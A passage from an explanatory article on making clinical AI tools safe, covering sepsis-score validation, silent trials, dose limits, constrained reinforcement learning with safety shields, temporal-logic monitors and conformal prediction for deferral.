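A distance check measures how unusual a patient is, but a model can also be wrong about common kinds of patients. People over 69 made up about a quarter of the hospital stays in Boston, so hardly any distance check would flag them as a group, yet the sepsis score raised a false alert for 32% of those without sepsis. Conversely, a 104-year-old with an obvious severe infection is unusual, but a model may well classify that patient correctly.

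*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) therefore proposes detecting cases that are "out of model scope". If *f*(*x*) is the model's output and Ω(*x*) is the true answer, the scope of the model is the set of inputs on which the two agree:

D_f = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)}

An ideal monitor accepts every input in this set and rejects all others. The set is specific to one trained model, so retraining changes it even if the patients stay the same. If two hospitals each train version 2 on their own records, the resulting models have different scopes.

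The ideal monitor is the right target, but nobody can build it, because it would need the true answer for each patient, and a hospital with that answer would not need the model. A real monitor has to estimate the chance of an error from indirect signs. *Harnessing artificial intelligence for enhanced veterinary diagnostics* (Pacholec, Flatland and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a microscope image that resembles the training images but produces an uncertain prediction. A confident error on such an image would still get through. For risk scores, the definition of an ideal monitor applies only after a cut-off has turned the score into an alert or no alert, because a predicted risk of 10% is neither right nor wrong for one patient.

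Pacholec and colleagues recommend measuring the share of wrong predictions that a monitor catches and the share of correct ones it rejects. Both rates matter because correct predictions usually outnumber wrong ones. In Boston, the score was wrong for about 133 of every 1,000 patients and right for about 867. A monitor that caught half of the wrong predictions and rejected a tenth of the correct ones would suppress about 67 wrong predictions and 87 correct ones. Excluding patient groups for whom local results are poor is cruder, but a hospital can do it with data it already has.

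### Deriving the domain from data

No committee could write down sensible limits for 66 inputs and all their interactions. Christensen and colleagues, who work at the German Aerospace Center, derive the domain from recorded data instead. They surround each recorded point *xᵢ* with a bell-shaped function that equals 1 at the point and falls towards 0 with distance:

αᵢ(x) = exp(−½ dᵢ(x)²)

Here *dᵢ* is a scaled distance like the one above, but with its own scales for each recorded point. The functions are wide where records are dense and narrow around isolated ones, so a single odd record cannot claim much territory. The method then combines them:

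α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x))(1 − α₂(x)) … (1 − α_N(x))

Two recorded points that each contribute 0.5 give a combined value of 0.75. A new case is inside the domain if α(*x*) reaches a threshold, which the developers set with held-out records as described earlier. If they also have examples known to be outside the domain, the method shrinks the functions near those examples until all of them fall below the threshold.

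The same data always produce the same domain, regardless of the order of the records, which helps auditors. The method also limits false exclusion. If the developers set the limit at 5%, at most 5% of future cases from the same population will wrongly fall outside the domain. The method sets no such limit on false inclusion, and it is certain to exclude only the dangerous conditions that somebody has recorded and labelled.

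Christensen and colleagues tested the method on aircraft collision avoidance, where the true domain was known. With 622,110 recorded states for vertical manoeuvres and a 10% limit on false exclusion, more than 99% of the test points that the method accepted were in the true domain. But it excluded 41% of the points that were in the domain, and 54% in the horizontal version, because the recorded flights did not cover large parts of it. The 10% limit did not prevent this because it applies only to cases like those on record.

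Gaps of this kind mostly reduce the number of patients for whom a hospital can use the tool. If the records contain few pregnant patients, the method will withhold the tool from many of them, which is inconvenient but cautious. It is worse when the tool performs badly in a region full of data. Christensen and colleagues state that unsafe conditions stay inside the domain if they are present in the data. A dense cluster of intensive care patients shows only that the hospital has treated many of them, not how well the score works for them.

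It is also unclear whether the method works with many parameters. In a test with only five parameters and a fixed threshold, it wrongly accepted 86% of the points outside the domain. Setting the threshold from held-out data largely fixed this, but five parameters is far fewer than 66. The guarantee also requires new cases to come from the same population as the old ones, which may not be true when a tool moves to another hospital.

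The more complex method may add little when the goal is only to detect whether a case falls outside the domain. On five artificial domains, a plain nearest-neighbour distance distinguished points inside from points outside almost equally well. Either method could give clinicians a first draft, but they would have to add exclusions based on outcomes.

### The Epic Sepsis Model since 2021

In 2021, University of Michigan researchers published what they described as the first independent validation of the first version of the Epic Sepsis Model, which was already running in hundreds of US hospitals. They reviewed 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays, or 7%. The model's AUROC was 0.63. Epic's own documentation gave 0.76 to 0.83, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among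 Michigan Medicine patients*.

The hospital used a cut-off score of 6, which was within the range that Epic suggested. This produced alerts in 18% of all stays, but the sensitivity was only 33% and the positive predictive value 12%. The score flagged just 183 patients with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics, or 7% of all patients with sepsis. The rest were either already being treated when the alert came or never flagged.

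Part of the gap lay in the definition of sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which the team considered imprecise. The university's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model also did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions.

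Local treatment practice may have been the most serious omission. The tool's first version used antibiotics as predictors, so its score could rise because a doctor already suspected infection. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a study in which the AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.47 when researchers counted only scores from before treatment began. At that stage, the model was slightly worse than chance at telling high-risk from low-risk patients. A hospital that wanted an early warning was therefore using the tool at a point in care when it did not work, even if every patient was eligible.

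Results for the first version are mixed. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* cites one hospital evaluation with an AUROC of 0.83 and 44% lower odds of death from sepsis after alerts began. This is weak evidence of benefit because it comes from a before-and-after comparison based on billing codes, and greater awareness may have added milder cases to the later group. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of the first version in two county emergency departments. Wong and colleagues include it among several evaluations that found poor discrimination and calibration.

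Epic released version 2 in 2022 and let hospitals train it on their own records. Wong and colleagues calculated both versions' scores for the same patients at four health systems:

| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.65–0.84 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Positive predictive value at 60% sensitivity | 7–14% | 13–26% |

Version 2 was better at every site. Its AUROC was still 0.80 to 0.90 when counting only scores from before clinicians first ordered antibiotics, cultures or a lactate test (a blood test doctors use when they suspect sepsis). In the evaluation at Mass General Brigham, the AUROC likewise did not fall when scores were counted only up to the first culture or antibiotic order, but it fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they were counted only up to the first lactate test. The original flaw therefore looks largely repaired, though there is some doubt about how much the score adds once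 a doctor is suspicious enough to order lactate.

Performance still depends on the hospital and on how sepsis is defined. In the same 198,494 stays at Mass General Brigham, three standard definitions gave between 2,366 and 5,832 cases, and AUROCs from 0.85 to 0.94. Version 2 did worse at the two specialist referral centres than at the systems with community or safety-net hospitals, possibly because sepsis that begins during a hospital stay is harder to predict. More than 100 organisations were still using the old version in August 2025.

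### Running silently before going live

*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* found that other Epic models also had lower AUROCs in practice than the company reported, and that these varied widely. A hospital therefore cannot infer from published results that it lies inside a tool's domain. It has to test the tool on its own patients (local validation).

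*Accelerating health system innovation* describes how the Duke Institute for Health Innovation tests models. Its staff first run a model on past records to measure its accuracy and the number of alerts per shift. When possible, they repeat the test on more recent patients and on patients from community hospitals. Models that pass then run silently on current patients, as the sepsis score did in Boston.

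Running a tool silently can expose failures that tests on past records miss. *The silent trial* describes a model that predicted whether infants with a swollen kidney had an obstruction. Its AUROC was 0.90 in development but 0.50 when the team ran it silently. The team found that the infants' ages, the side of the obstructed kidney and the image format differed from the development data. After corrections, the AUROC was between 0.85 and 0.91 in two silent datasets. Age and image format are obvious things to include in a written domain, but few people would have thought to include the side of the obstructed kidney.

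Past records can also misrepresent when data become available. *DEPLOYR* reports a silent trial of 12 models that predicted laboratory results. Their AUROCs were generally several percentage points lower than on past data, perhaps partly because the live system lacked some fields that appeared available in the data warehouse. *DEPLOYR* recommends using the silent results to decide whether to go live.

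Running a sepsis score silently first also keeps its alerts from influencing which patients are counted as having sepsis. Under the definition Wong and colleagues used, a patient counts as a case only if clinicians order a culture and give antibiotics. An alert that staff can see may prompt those orders, making the alert more likely to be counted as correct. Wong and colleagues could not avoid this risk because their hospitals already relied on sepsis alerts, but they found no significant change in the sepsis rate after the switch to version 2.

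The test also has to last long enough. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 stays a month, of which 33 involve sepsis, and the true sensitivity is 60%. After one month, the 95% margin of error on the measured sensitivity is about 17 percentage points. Reducing it to 5 points takes roughly 370 cases, or 11 months. Subgroups take much longer because they have fewer cases. In Boston, only 54 of the 1,049 sepsis cases were in people under 34. A short trial can reveal a broken data feed or a useless model, but it can't establish that the score is safe for young adults.

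*A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* recommends that teams add deliberately difficult inputs before live use, such as images distorted by metal implants, because a few months of ordinary cases may not include them. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* cites a review that found no formal guidance for silent trials in healthcare. There is no agreed pass mark, so a hospital should set its own minimum sensitivity and maximum alert rate before it sees any results. A pass applies only to the version and period tested, and may no longer hold if patients or practice change. A silent trial also doesn't test how users respond to the score, because nobody has to act on it yet.

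## Ruling out dangerous treatment recommendations

A patient can meet every entry condition for a dosing tool and still receive a dangerous recommendation from it. A dose that is right for a patient in the morning may be harmful by the afternoon, so restricting which patients are eligible cannot rule out dangerous doses. A safety envelope also needs limits that depend on both the patient's current state and the proposed treatment.

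### From a harm to a constraint

Hazard analysis is a systematic search for ways a system could cause harm. For a treatment adviser, analysts start with a harm, identify the combination of patient state and action that would produce it, and write a constraint that rules out that combination. Jia, Lawton and colleagues (2021) did this in *Safety-Driven Design of Machine Learning for Sepsis Treatment* for a learned model that recommends intravenous fluids and vasopressors in sepsis.

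Two safety engineers, two machine learning engineers and an intensive care consultant examined how the vasopressor was delivered. They identified six hazards by asking what would happen if staff omitted the drug or gave it unnecessarily, late or incorrectly. One hazard was a sudden change between two consecutive doses. Noradrenaline, a common vasopressor, has a half-life of seconds or minutes, so a change of dose affects patients almost at once. A sharp cut can make blood pressure collapse, and a sharp rise can push it dangerously high or disturb the heart's rhythm.

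Here the relevant state is the patient's current dose, and the action is the next dose. Jia and colleagues classed a dose change of more than 0.75 micrograms per kilogram per minute as hazardous. Their model chose among five dose levels with typical values from 0 to 0.786, so only a jump between no drug and the highest level exceeded this limit. A jump from the lowest active dose to the highest, a change of 0.746, was within the limit but is unlikely to be much safer.

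They also listed 19 possible causes of a sudden change. Five came from the model's design or training. Constraints on the model cannot prevent others, such as a kinked line, a failed pump or a nurse's miscalculation.

Developers and hospitals can enforce a constraint in several ways. The table shows what each method would do if a model proposed raising noradrenaline from 0 to 0.8 in one step.

| Method | Effect on the proposed jump |
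|---|---|
| Soft limit | Staff see a warning and can confirm the dose |
| Hard limit | The pump or ordering software refuses the dose |
| Penalty during training | The model learns to propose such jumps less often |
| Shield at run time | Software checks the proposal and blocks, penalises or replaces it before it takes effect |

### Dose limits in pumps and prescribing software

Hospitals have long used dose limits that involve no machine learning. A smart infusion pump compares the rate a nurse enters with the preset limits for that drug and ward in the hospital's drug library. *Exploring the Current Landscape of Intravenous Infusion Practices and Errors (ECLIPSE)* defines a soft limit as one the clinician can override after confirming the dose, and a hard limit as one the clinician cannot override.

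*Monitoring smart infusion pumps in adult intensive care units* (Narváez-Martínez, Rosas-Santana and colleagues, 2026) analysed 35,738 infusions from 2023 at a hospital in Bogotá. The pumps logged 9,995 overrides of soft limits and 5,589 blocks at hard limits. For noradrenaline, the hard limit was 0.8 micrograms per kilogram per minute, and the blocked entries ranged from 0.9 to 280. An entry of 280 is surely a slip, perhaps in the units or the decimal point, but an entry of 0.9 may well be deliberate, since doctors occasionally use doses that high for the sickest patients. Pump logs alone are not enough to tell slips from considered decisions, yet the paper presents the blocks as prevented errors.

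Staff could also bypass hard limits by running the pump in a basic mode that does not identify the drug, as they did in 34% of the infusions. *Smart pumps improve medication safety but increase alert burden in neonatal care* found the same workaround in 11–16% of infusions, and nurses there said the library lacked many of the fluids they used.

Even when staff use the library, the pump has data on the drug and the ward but very little on the patient. Most wrong doses are within the range that is right for some patients, so the pump doesn't flag them. The ECLIPSE protocol cites a survey of one hospital that found 37 infusions running at the wrong rate and 14 with the wrong drug. The surveyors estimated that standalone smart pumps would have prevented only one of these errors.

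Hard limits in prescribing software can delay treatment. In a randomised trial, Penn Medicine, the University of Pennsylvania's health system, assigned nearly 2,000 clinicians to either the usual pharmacist check or an almost unbreakable block on prescribing warfarin, which prevents clots, together with an antibiotic that can increase its effect and cause bleeding. Clinicians did not reorder the drug within ten minutes after 57.2% of alerts in the block group, compared with 13.5% in the other group. But the university's review board stopped the trial after six months because the block had delayed treatment for four patients. The percentages measure prescribing, so they do not show how many bleeds the block prevented.

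Such harm seems uncommon. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* reviewed 69 studies and found that almost all reported better prescribing. It singled out the Pennsylvania trial and one other study, in which surgical infections rose after an alert encouraged shorter courses of preventive antibiotics.

It is sensible to reserve hard limits for doses that no patient could need, such as 280, and to use soft limits for doses that are unusual but sometimes right. A hospital can test its limits before anyone relies on them. *Dose error reduction software in medication safety risk management* describes a neonatal unit that used its own past error reports to test whether the proposed pump limits would have caught the errors.

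### Penalties during training

Developers can also discourage a dangerous recommendation while they train the model. In reinforcement learning, a model learns a policy, a rule for choosing an action in each state, by collecting rewards for good results. Medical versions normally learn from past records, because trying out treatments on patients to see what happens would be unethical. One such model, the AI Clinician, sorts patients into 750 states by vital signs and laboratory results and picks one of 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses for each state, according to *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023). Its reward was positive if the patient was alive after 90 days and negative if not.

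A penalty lowers the reward, or raises the model's training error, when a decision breaks a constraint. Jia and colleagues penalised changes in vasopressor dose above 0.75, and gave the model the latest dose change as an extra input so that it could learn to account for it. The original model would have made at least one such change in 35% of 2,160 test patients, compared with 8% for the new model and 3% for clinicians. Jia and colleagues judged that the new model met the requirement that sudden changes should be "close to clinician practice", but they had not set a number in advance, and 8% is nearly three times the clinicians' rate.

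### The AI Clinician study

The most detailed test of this approach used Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS), a method from the University of York. AMLAS links each hazard of the whole system to a safety requirement for the learned component, and each requirement to evidence that the component meets it. Developers work from requirements through data, training and validation to deployment, returning to earlier stages as evidence comes in. The University of York's *Rewards and reprimands* (2022) reports that applying AMLAS to the AI Clinician showed it had no hard-coded rules to stop it from making obviously dangerous decisions.

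Festor and colleagues asked clinicians to define such decisions for too low and too high a dose of each drug. They then looked for these decisions in MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive care records. In the table, MAP is mean arterial pressure and CVP is central venous pressure, a rough guide to how much fluid is in the circulation. Both are in millimetres of mercury.

| Scenario | Patient's state | Unsafe decision | How often clinicians took it in that state |
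|---|---|---|---|
| A | MAP below 55 | No vasopressor and at most 20 mL of fluid an hour | 54% of 29,089 |
| B | MAP above 95 | Highest vasopressor dose, over 0.65 µg/kg/min | 2.5% of 118,869 |
| C | MAP 55 or less and CVP 5 or less | No fluid | 54% of 661 |
| D | MAP 75 or more, CVP 15 or more, and over 10 litres of accumulated fluid | Highest fluid dose, over 240 mL an hour | 37% of 9,409 |

The researchers retrained the model with a penalty of 30 points for each recorded decision that matched a scenario. They found by trial and error that a penalty of this size was needed to change the model's behaviour.

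Across 984,269 data points, clinicians made 21,489 unsafe decisions. The original AI Clinician would have made 20,079, and the retrained one 18,929. (The clinicians' counts in the four scenarios add up to 22,489, which is 1,000 more than the published total, so one of the figures is probably a misprint.) Festor and colleagues emphasise that the retrained model made 12% fewer unsafe decisions than clinicians. The original model had already achieved about half of that reduction, and the penalty removed only about 6% of its unsafe recommendations.

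The overall rates of unsafe decisions, 2.2% for clinicians and 1.9% for the retrained model, also look low because most patients were not in any of the four states where the study defined a treatment as unsafe. Only about 158,000 data points fell into those states, and in them the retrained model still chose the forbidden treatment about one time in eight.

A penalty has this weakness because it lowers the score of the forbidden decision without ruling it out. If the model estimates that an unsafe dose is worth 40 points more than any alternative, a 30-point penalty does not change its choice. Coarse states may add to the problem. If one of the 750 groups contains patients with pressures of 53 and 58, a model that picks a single action for the whole group cannot apply a rule that separates them at 55.

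A simple software filter could bring the count to zero. When a patient's recorded pressure is below 55, it would remove the forbidden combinations from the 25 options before the model chooses. This would add the hard-coded rule that the hazard analysis found missing and that retraining did not supply, but it would be a good idea only if the rule were correct.

### Disputed thresholds and missing context

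Clinicians' behavior gives reason to doubt the rules. In scenario A, intensive care staff did what the rules define as dangerous more than half the time. Some of these cases may reflect neglect due to heavy workloads, but it is hard to believe that all of them do.

Festor and colleagues trained further models to find out which patients received these decisions. Patients in scenario A tended to be less ill, with fewer failing organs and lower lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen. Doctors may have chosen to tolerate a low pressure in patients who were otherwise doing well. The data probably also included some patients near the end of life whose doctors had stopped active treatment. In scenario B, a high pressure can be intentional. Doctors raise it after some brain haemorrhages to keep blood flowing through narrowed arteries. The model's inputs may not include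 any of these reasons.

The thresholds are also open to dispute. Clinicians have no agreed definition of low or high blood pressure in this setting, and Festor and colleagues used CVP, a poor measure of fluid volume, because the records held nothing better. When they repeated the comparison between clinicians and the original model over a range of blood pressure limits, the model made fewer unsafe decisions in scenarios A, B and D, but the difference in scenario C was not statistically significant. The ranking is therefore fairly robust to the exact cut-off, although this does not make any particular cut-off suitable as an absolute ban.

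Software that only advises doctors can take a middle course between penalizing a treatment and banning it. It can withhold the forbidden recommendation, show which rule it broke, and leave the decision to the doctor. If an absolute rule is wrong, it does much less damage when it restricts only what the software may recommend than when it restricts what the patient may receive.

### Estimating the effect on patients

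Making fewer forbidden decisions does not necessarily improve patients' outcomes. To estimate outcomes without a trial, researchers use off-policy evaluation, which uses records of patients treated by clinicians to predict how they would have fared under a new policy. Festor and colleagues obtained a median value of 99.5 for the original model, 90 for the retrained one and 0 for clinicians. The first two figures are not directly comparable, because the retrained model's score includes the penalties. They did not assess the outcomes of the decisions they labelled safe or unsafe.

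The basic difficulty is a shortage of relevant patients, because records are most informative where the clinician chose the treatment the model would have recommended. If the treatments matched a quarter of the time at each step, they would match throughout a ten-step course in about one patient in a million. Evaluation methods have to compensate for the missing patients with weights or learned predictions.

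Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026), in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, tested such predictions in a simulator, where they could check the answers. They trained insulin-dosing models on records from 30 virtual patients and then ran the models on the same simulator. They examined the effect of combining irregular hospital records into equal time intervals, which researchers usually do when preparing data. In sepsis research, the interval is commonly four hours. Suppose a patient's glucose rises at 1:00 and a nurse increases the insulin at 1:30. If both events fall in the same interval, the prepared data can make the rise look like a result of the extra insulin. In real intensive care records, more than 70% of such pairs ended up in the wrong order.

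In a fairly simple simulator of insulin treatment, every model that learned from four-hour data did worse than the simulated clinician who had generated the records. Off-policy evaluation on the same data predicted results 1.5 to 3 times better than the models achieved. With unprocessed data, the predictions were reasonably accurate for the two models that went beyond imitation. The size of the error may not carry over to sepsis, but the overestimation is a reason to distrust high scores. Frost and colleagues reviewed 50 medical studies of this kind and found only three that had tested their models prospectively in people.

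### Constrained decision processes

The penalty of 30 points mixed safety and benefit into a single score. A constrained Markov decision process keeps them apart. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, a reward and the probabilities of moving from one state to the next, which depend only on the present state and action. The constrained version adds a cost *C* for unsafe events and a budget *d* for the total cost. The model looks for the policy that achieves

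maximum E[Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ)], subject to E[Σ γᵗ C(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ d

where *sₜ* and *aₜ* are the state and action at time *t*, *R* is the reward, E is the average over possible courses of events, and γ is a discount factor that gives later events less weight.

Many training methods enforce a limit on average harm by maximising reward minus λ times harm. They raise λ while average harm is above the limit and lower it when average harm is below. The developer therefore has to choose a tolerable amount of harm instead of the size of a penalty, so clinicians can discuss the choice.

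However, the budget applies to an average. Suppose the cost is the number of hours of low blood glucose, and the budget is half an hour per patient per day. Ignoring the discount, a policy meets the budget if 95 patients have no low glucose in a day and five have ten hours of it.

The choice of safety cost matters just as much. *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates the safety cost from the reward for sepsis treatment and bases it mainly on lactate. *Interaction-Limited Safe Continuous-Time RL for Dynamical Medical Treatment* (2026) sets the lactate limit at 8.5 mmol/L and describes it as conservative. Doctors usually consider lactate above about 2 mmol/L raised, so a patient who reaches 8.5 is already gravely ill. Lactate also measures the patient's condition rather than the dose, so a patient may exceed the limit on arrival, before the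 model has recommended anything, and a harmful dose may leave lactate unchanged for hours.

### Safe in training, unsafe on new patients

A policy that meets its budget for the patients it was trained on may exceed it for others. In *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) measured how often this happens with eight algorithms, most of which solve constrained decision processes. They built a diabetes simulator in which the software recommends insulin doses and meals to virtual patients who do not always comply. The simulator covers type 1 diabetes with an insulin pump and type 2 with and without one, each in children, adolescents and adults, which gives nine patient groups and 72 combinations of group and algorithm.

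For each group, they trained every algorithm on one virtual patient and tested it on others with different insulin sensitivity and absorption. The main measure was time in range, the share of time that blood glucose stays between 70 and 180 mg/dL. The table's last three columns give the percentage-point change from adding a shield.

| Algorithm | Training patient | Unseen patients | Shield, type 1 | Shield, type 2 with pump | Shield, type 2 without pump |
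|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 87.3% | 76.7% | +4.7 | +13.5 | +5.2 |
| CUP | 89.4% | 77.7% | −0.2 | +4.2 | +3.7 |
| FOCOPS | 88.1% | 75.4% | +3.1 | +3.5 | +5.4 |
| CRPO | 84.9% | 74.5% | +7.8 | +8.0 | +11.8 |
| PCPO | 36.7% | 38.8% | −0.1 | +2.0 | +2.9 |
| PPO-Lag | 85.3% | 75.2% | +8.1 | +14.2 | +4.5 |
| RCPO | 83.0% | 74.1% | +6.9 | +12.7 | +0.9 |
| TRPO-Lag | 82.8% | 74.4% | +5.8 | +4.1 | +0.7 |

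The safety targets were more than 80% of time in range and a score below 5 on an index of glucose risk. Every algorithm except PCPO met both targets on the training patient, but none met either target on unseen patients. Training on a single patient is a severe test, and a developer with data on hundreds of people would probably see a smaller gap. But the seven algorithms that had learned to control glucose all lost between 8 and 13 points, so the problem is unlikely to be specific to any one of them.

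### A shield that forecasts glucose

The shield checks the trained policy's recommendations while the system runs, without changing the policy itself. To do this, it must predict how each recommendation would affect the particular patient, whose insulin sensitivity has not been measured.

Kwon and colleagues trained a predictor that contains several models of how glucose changes. For a new patient, it calculates the weighted mixture of these models that best fits recent glucose, insulin and meal data, so it adapts to the patient without retraining. Its average error over two hours was about 11% lower than that of the better of two alternatives.

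The shield's next step depends on the patient's current glucose. Below 60 mg/dL, it blocks all insulin and calls for fast-acting carbohydrate without making a forecast. At 80 or above, it pairs each of the policy's highest-ranked insulin doses with every meal option and forecasts the result. It penalises any combination that it predicts will take glucose below 80 or above an upper limit set somewhat under 180. The lower limit of 80 leaves a margin for forecasting error, because low glucose is clinically defined as below 70.

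This margin provides a probabilistic guarantee. If there is, for example, a 95% chance that the predictor will not overestimate glucose by more than 10 mg/dL at any point in the forecast, a recommendation that passes the check at 80 mg/dL has at least a 95% chance of keeping glucose at 70 mg/dL or above. As with a barrier function, the guarantee depends on the accuracy of the model.

The guarantee has two gaps. First, the shield makes a risky recommendation less likely but still possible. The policy assigns each action a probability. A penalty *M* multiplies a risky action's probability by e⁻ᴹ, and the software then rescales all the probabilities to add up to one. If the policy gives a dangerous dose a 90% probability and a safe one 10%, a penalty of 3 leaves the dangerous dose with a 31% chance. A penalty of about 9 would reduce this to one in a thousand, but no finite penalty makes it zero.

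Second, the shield makes no forecasts when glucose is between 60 and 80. Kwon and colleagues found that small amounts of noise in this range made it recommend carbohydrate repeatedly and unnecessarily, so they turned the check off there and relied on the policy alone. A patient at 65 already has low glucose by the clinical definition, yet the shield would not block a recommendation for more insulin. Keeping a simple ban on extra insulin in this range would seem to prevent this without any forecast.

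The shield still helped in most settings. For PPO-Lag in type 2 diabetes with a pump, time in range rose by 14 points to 93%. The shield did little for PCPO because it can only choose among the actions a policy proposes, and PCPO proposed poor ones. For three algorithms in type 2 diabetes without a pump, time in range improved slightly but glucose swings became larger, which could offset some of the benefit.

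Kwon and colleagues also tried a shield with fixed rules and no forecast, which often made matters worse than having no shield. A large correction for high glucose overshot, the resulting low triggered a recommendation to eat, and glucose rose again. A rule that is sensible for a single decision can therefore be harmful when software applies it repeatedly.

All of these results come from simulation, and the predictor learned from data from the same simulator. Unannounced meals and sudden stress are ordinary events for anyone with diabetes, and Kwon and colleagues warn that either could invalidate the predictor's forecasts.

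### Writing rules about time

Many clinical rules concern a sequence of events and cannot be reduced to a single threshold. Signal temporal logic is a formal language for writing such rules so that a computer can check them against a stream of measurements. Its operators include "always" (□) and "eventually" (◇), which can be limited to a time window.

Franchini, Mallardi and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Pathways as Safety Specifications for Physical AI in Hospital Wards*, propose translating clinical pathways, the written plans for a patient's care, into this language. Their example is a patient with high blood pressure, whose systolic pressure (BP) should lie between 110 and 140 at every scheduled reading:

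□ (110 ≤ BP ≤ 140)

The logic can return a number as well as a verdict. This number, the robustness, is the distance to the nearest limit, and it is negative if the reading breaks the rule:

robustness = min(BP − 110, 140 − BP)

A reading of 135 has a robustness of 5, and a reading of 152 has a robustness of −12. Because this is an "always" rule, the robustness of the whole day is that of the worst reading, here −12. For an "eventually" rule, it is that of the best reading in the window. One of their rules requires blood pressure to fall between one and three hours after the patient takes a pill. If it does not fall, the monitor can confirm the failure only when the three hours are over.

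Franchini and colleagues suggest using robustness to rank alerts by severity, but this needs care because the scores have different units. In their invented example of one day's monitoring, a cuff measurement cut short after 9 seconds scores −21, apparently worse than the blood pressure of 152. They also attach a separate confidence score, calculated by conformal prediction, so that staff can judge both how severe a problem is and how well established it is. Nobody has deployed the monitor, which is designed for a hospital robot. Deploying it would first require translating each pathway into logic and justifying every number in it.

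### Monitors for the artificial pancreas

An artificial pancreas reads a glucose sensor and controls an insulin pump, so engineers can apply such rules to it more directly. Zhou, Ahmed and colleagues (2021), in *Data-driven Design of Context-aware Monitors for Hazard Prediction in Artificial Pancreas Systems*, began with two harms, the complications of low and of high glucose. They then listed combinations of glucose, its trend, the insulin still active in the body and the pump command that could lead to either. The result was 12 rules. One of them reads:

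□ (glucose below target and falling, and active insulin above β and rising ⇒ do not increase insulin)

The form of the rule comes from clinical knowledge, but the threshold β has to be estimated from data. To estimate β, Zhou and colleagues introduced faults into the control software in thousands of simulated nights and recorded which ones caused hazards. In one simulator, the share of faults that caused a hazard ranged from 7% in one virtual patient to 92% in another. Thresholds fitted to each patient therefore worked much better than shared ones. For three patients they examined closely, shared thresholds missed between 21% and 28% of hazards, while individual thresholds missed at most 2%.

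The monitor usually gave about two hours' warning, but acting on its warnings prevented only 54% of the hazards, partly because the pump could not remove excess insulin. False alarms also created new hazards, because the monitor responded to predicted high glucose by giving the maximum dose of insulin. The 12 rules created eight new hazards, while a decision tree, a standard machine learning method, created 227 and prevented fewer of the original ones. The simulated patients did not eat or exercise. The tests also did not cover faulty glucose sensors, which would give wrong readings to both the monitor and the controller.

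Marketed automated insulin systems rely on comparatively simple protections. The systems read a sensor every few minutes, adjust the background flow of insulin, and reduce or suspend it when glucose is low or predicted to be soon. Most still depend on the wearer to announce meals. Suspending insulin is a reasonable fallback because a short interruption rarely does harm, but it takes effect slowly, so a wearer whose glucose is already falling fast may still need to eat.

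## Deferring uncertain cases to a clinician

Deferral means passing a case to a clinician because the model is not reliable enough on it. Limits on a diagnostic tool have to depend on the model's reliability on each case, because few diagnoses are dangerous in themselves and a ban on dangerous outputs is therefore of little use. For example, "no cancer" is correct for about 99% of screening mammograms but a serious error for the rest.

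### Answering only when confident

Selective prediction lets a model decline to answer. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026) describes it as giving fewer answers in exchange for a lower risk of error, and credits the idea to El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010). For each case, the software shows the prediction if the model's confidence reaches a threshold λ, and otherwise defers.

Suppose a model reads 1,000 X-rays and gets 100 wrong. If it answers only the 700 on which it is most confident, and 14 of those answers are wrong, its error rate falls from 10% to 2%. The other 86 errors are among the 300 X-rays it defers. Deferring lowers the error rate only to the extent that the model is more confident when it is right than when it is wrong.

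A developer can choose λ so that the accuracy of the answered cases reaches a target with a stated probability. Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025), in *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, tried this on images of skin and tumour tissue. The accuracy they could guarantee depended heavily on the amount of data. On the tissue images, 10,000 labelled examples let them guarantee higher accuracy than 1,000 did.

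### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces the single answer with a list that contains the true answer at a chosen rate. The most common version works like this:

1. Train the model on some of the records and set aside *n* others for calibration.
2. For each calibration patient, calculate a score for how badly the model's output fits the truth, such as 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the true diagnosis.
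3. Choose a tolerated miss rate α, sort the scores from smallest to largest, and take the one in position *k* = (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Call it *q*.
4. For a new patient, list every diagnosis whose score is at most *q*.

With 99 calibration patients and a tolerated miss rate of 5%, *k* is 95. If the 95th score is 0.88, the list includes every diagnosis the model gives a probability of at least 12%. A breathless patient with probabilities of 70% for pneumonia, 18% for heart failure, 8% for chronic lung disease and 4% for a clot would get a list containing pneumonia and heart failure.

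The guarantee is

P(true answer is in the list) ≥ 1 − α

and it rests on the ranking argument that also sets the threshold for unusual patients. Here, 95 of the 100 possible places for the new patient's score lie at or below the cut-off. Nothing in the argument requires a good model. A poor one just produces longer lists.

It requires exchangeability, which *Conformal Prediction for Natural Language Processing* (2024) defines as a joint probability that stays the same when the cases are reordered. In a hospital, this means the new patient could as easily have been one of the calibration patients. A different scanner or a change in how common each disease is can break the assumption. Mehrtens and colleagues trained models on tissue slides from three clinics, and on slides from two others, the lists contained the correct label less often than the promised rate. Recalibrating on 1,000 images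 from the new clinics restored that rate.

Hospitals would also calibrate once and use the result for months, but the guarantee is an average over many possible calibration samples. Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues measured the difference in *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025), using images of colon tissue and a coverage target of 90%. When they calibrated on 10 images, 19% of the calibrations gave lists that contained the correct answer less than 85% of the time. The shortfall disappeared at 200 images.

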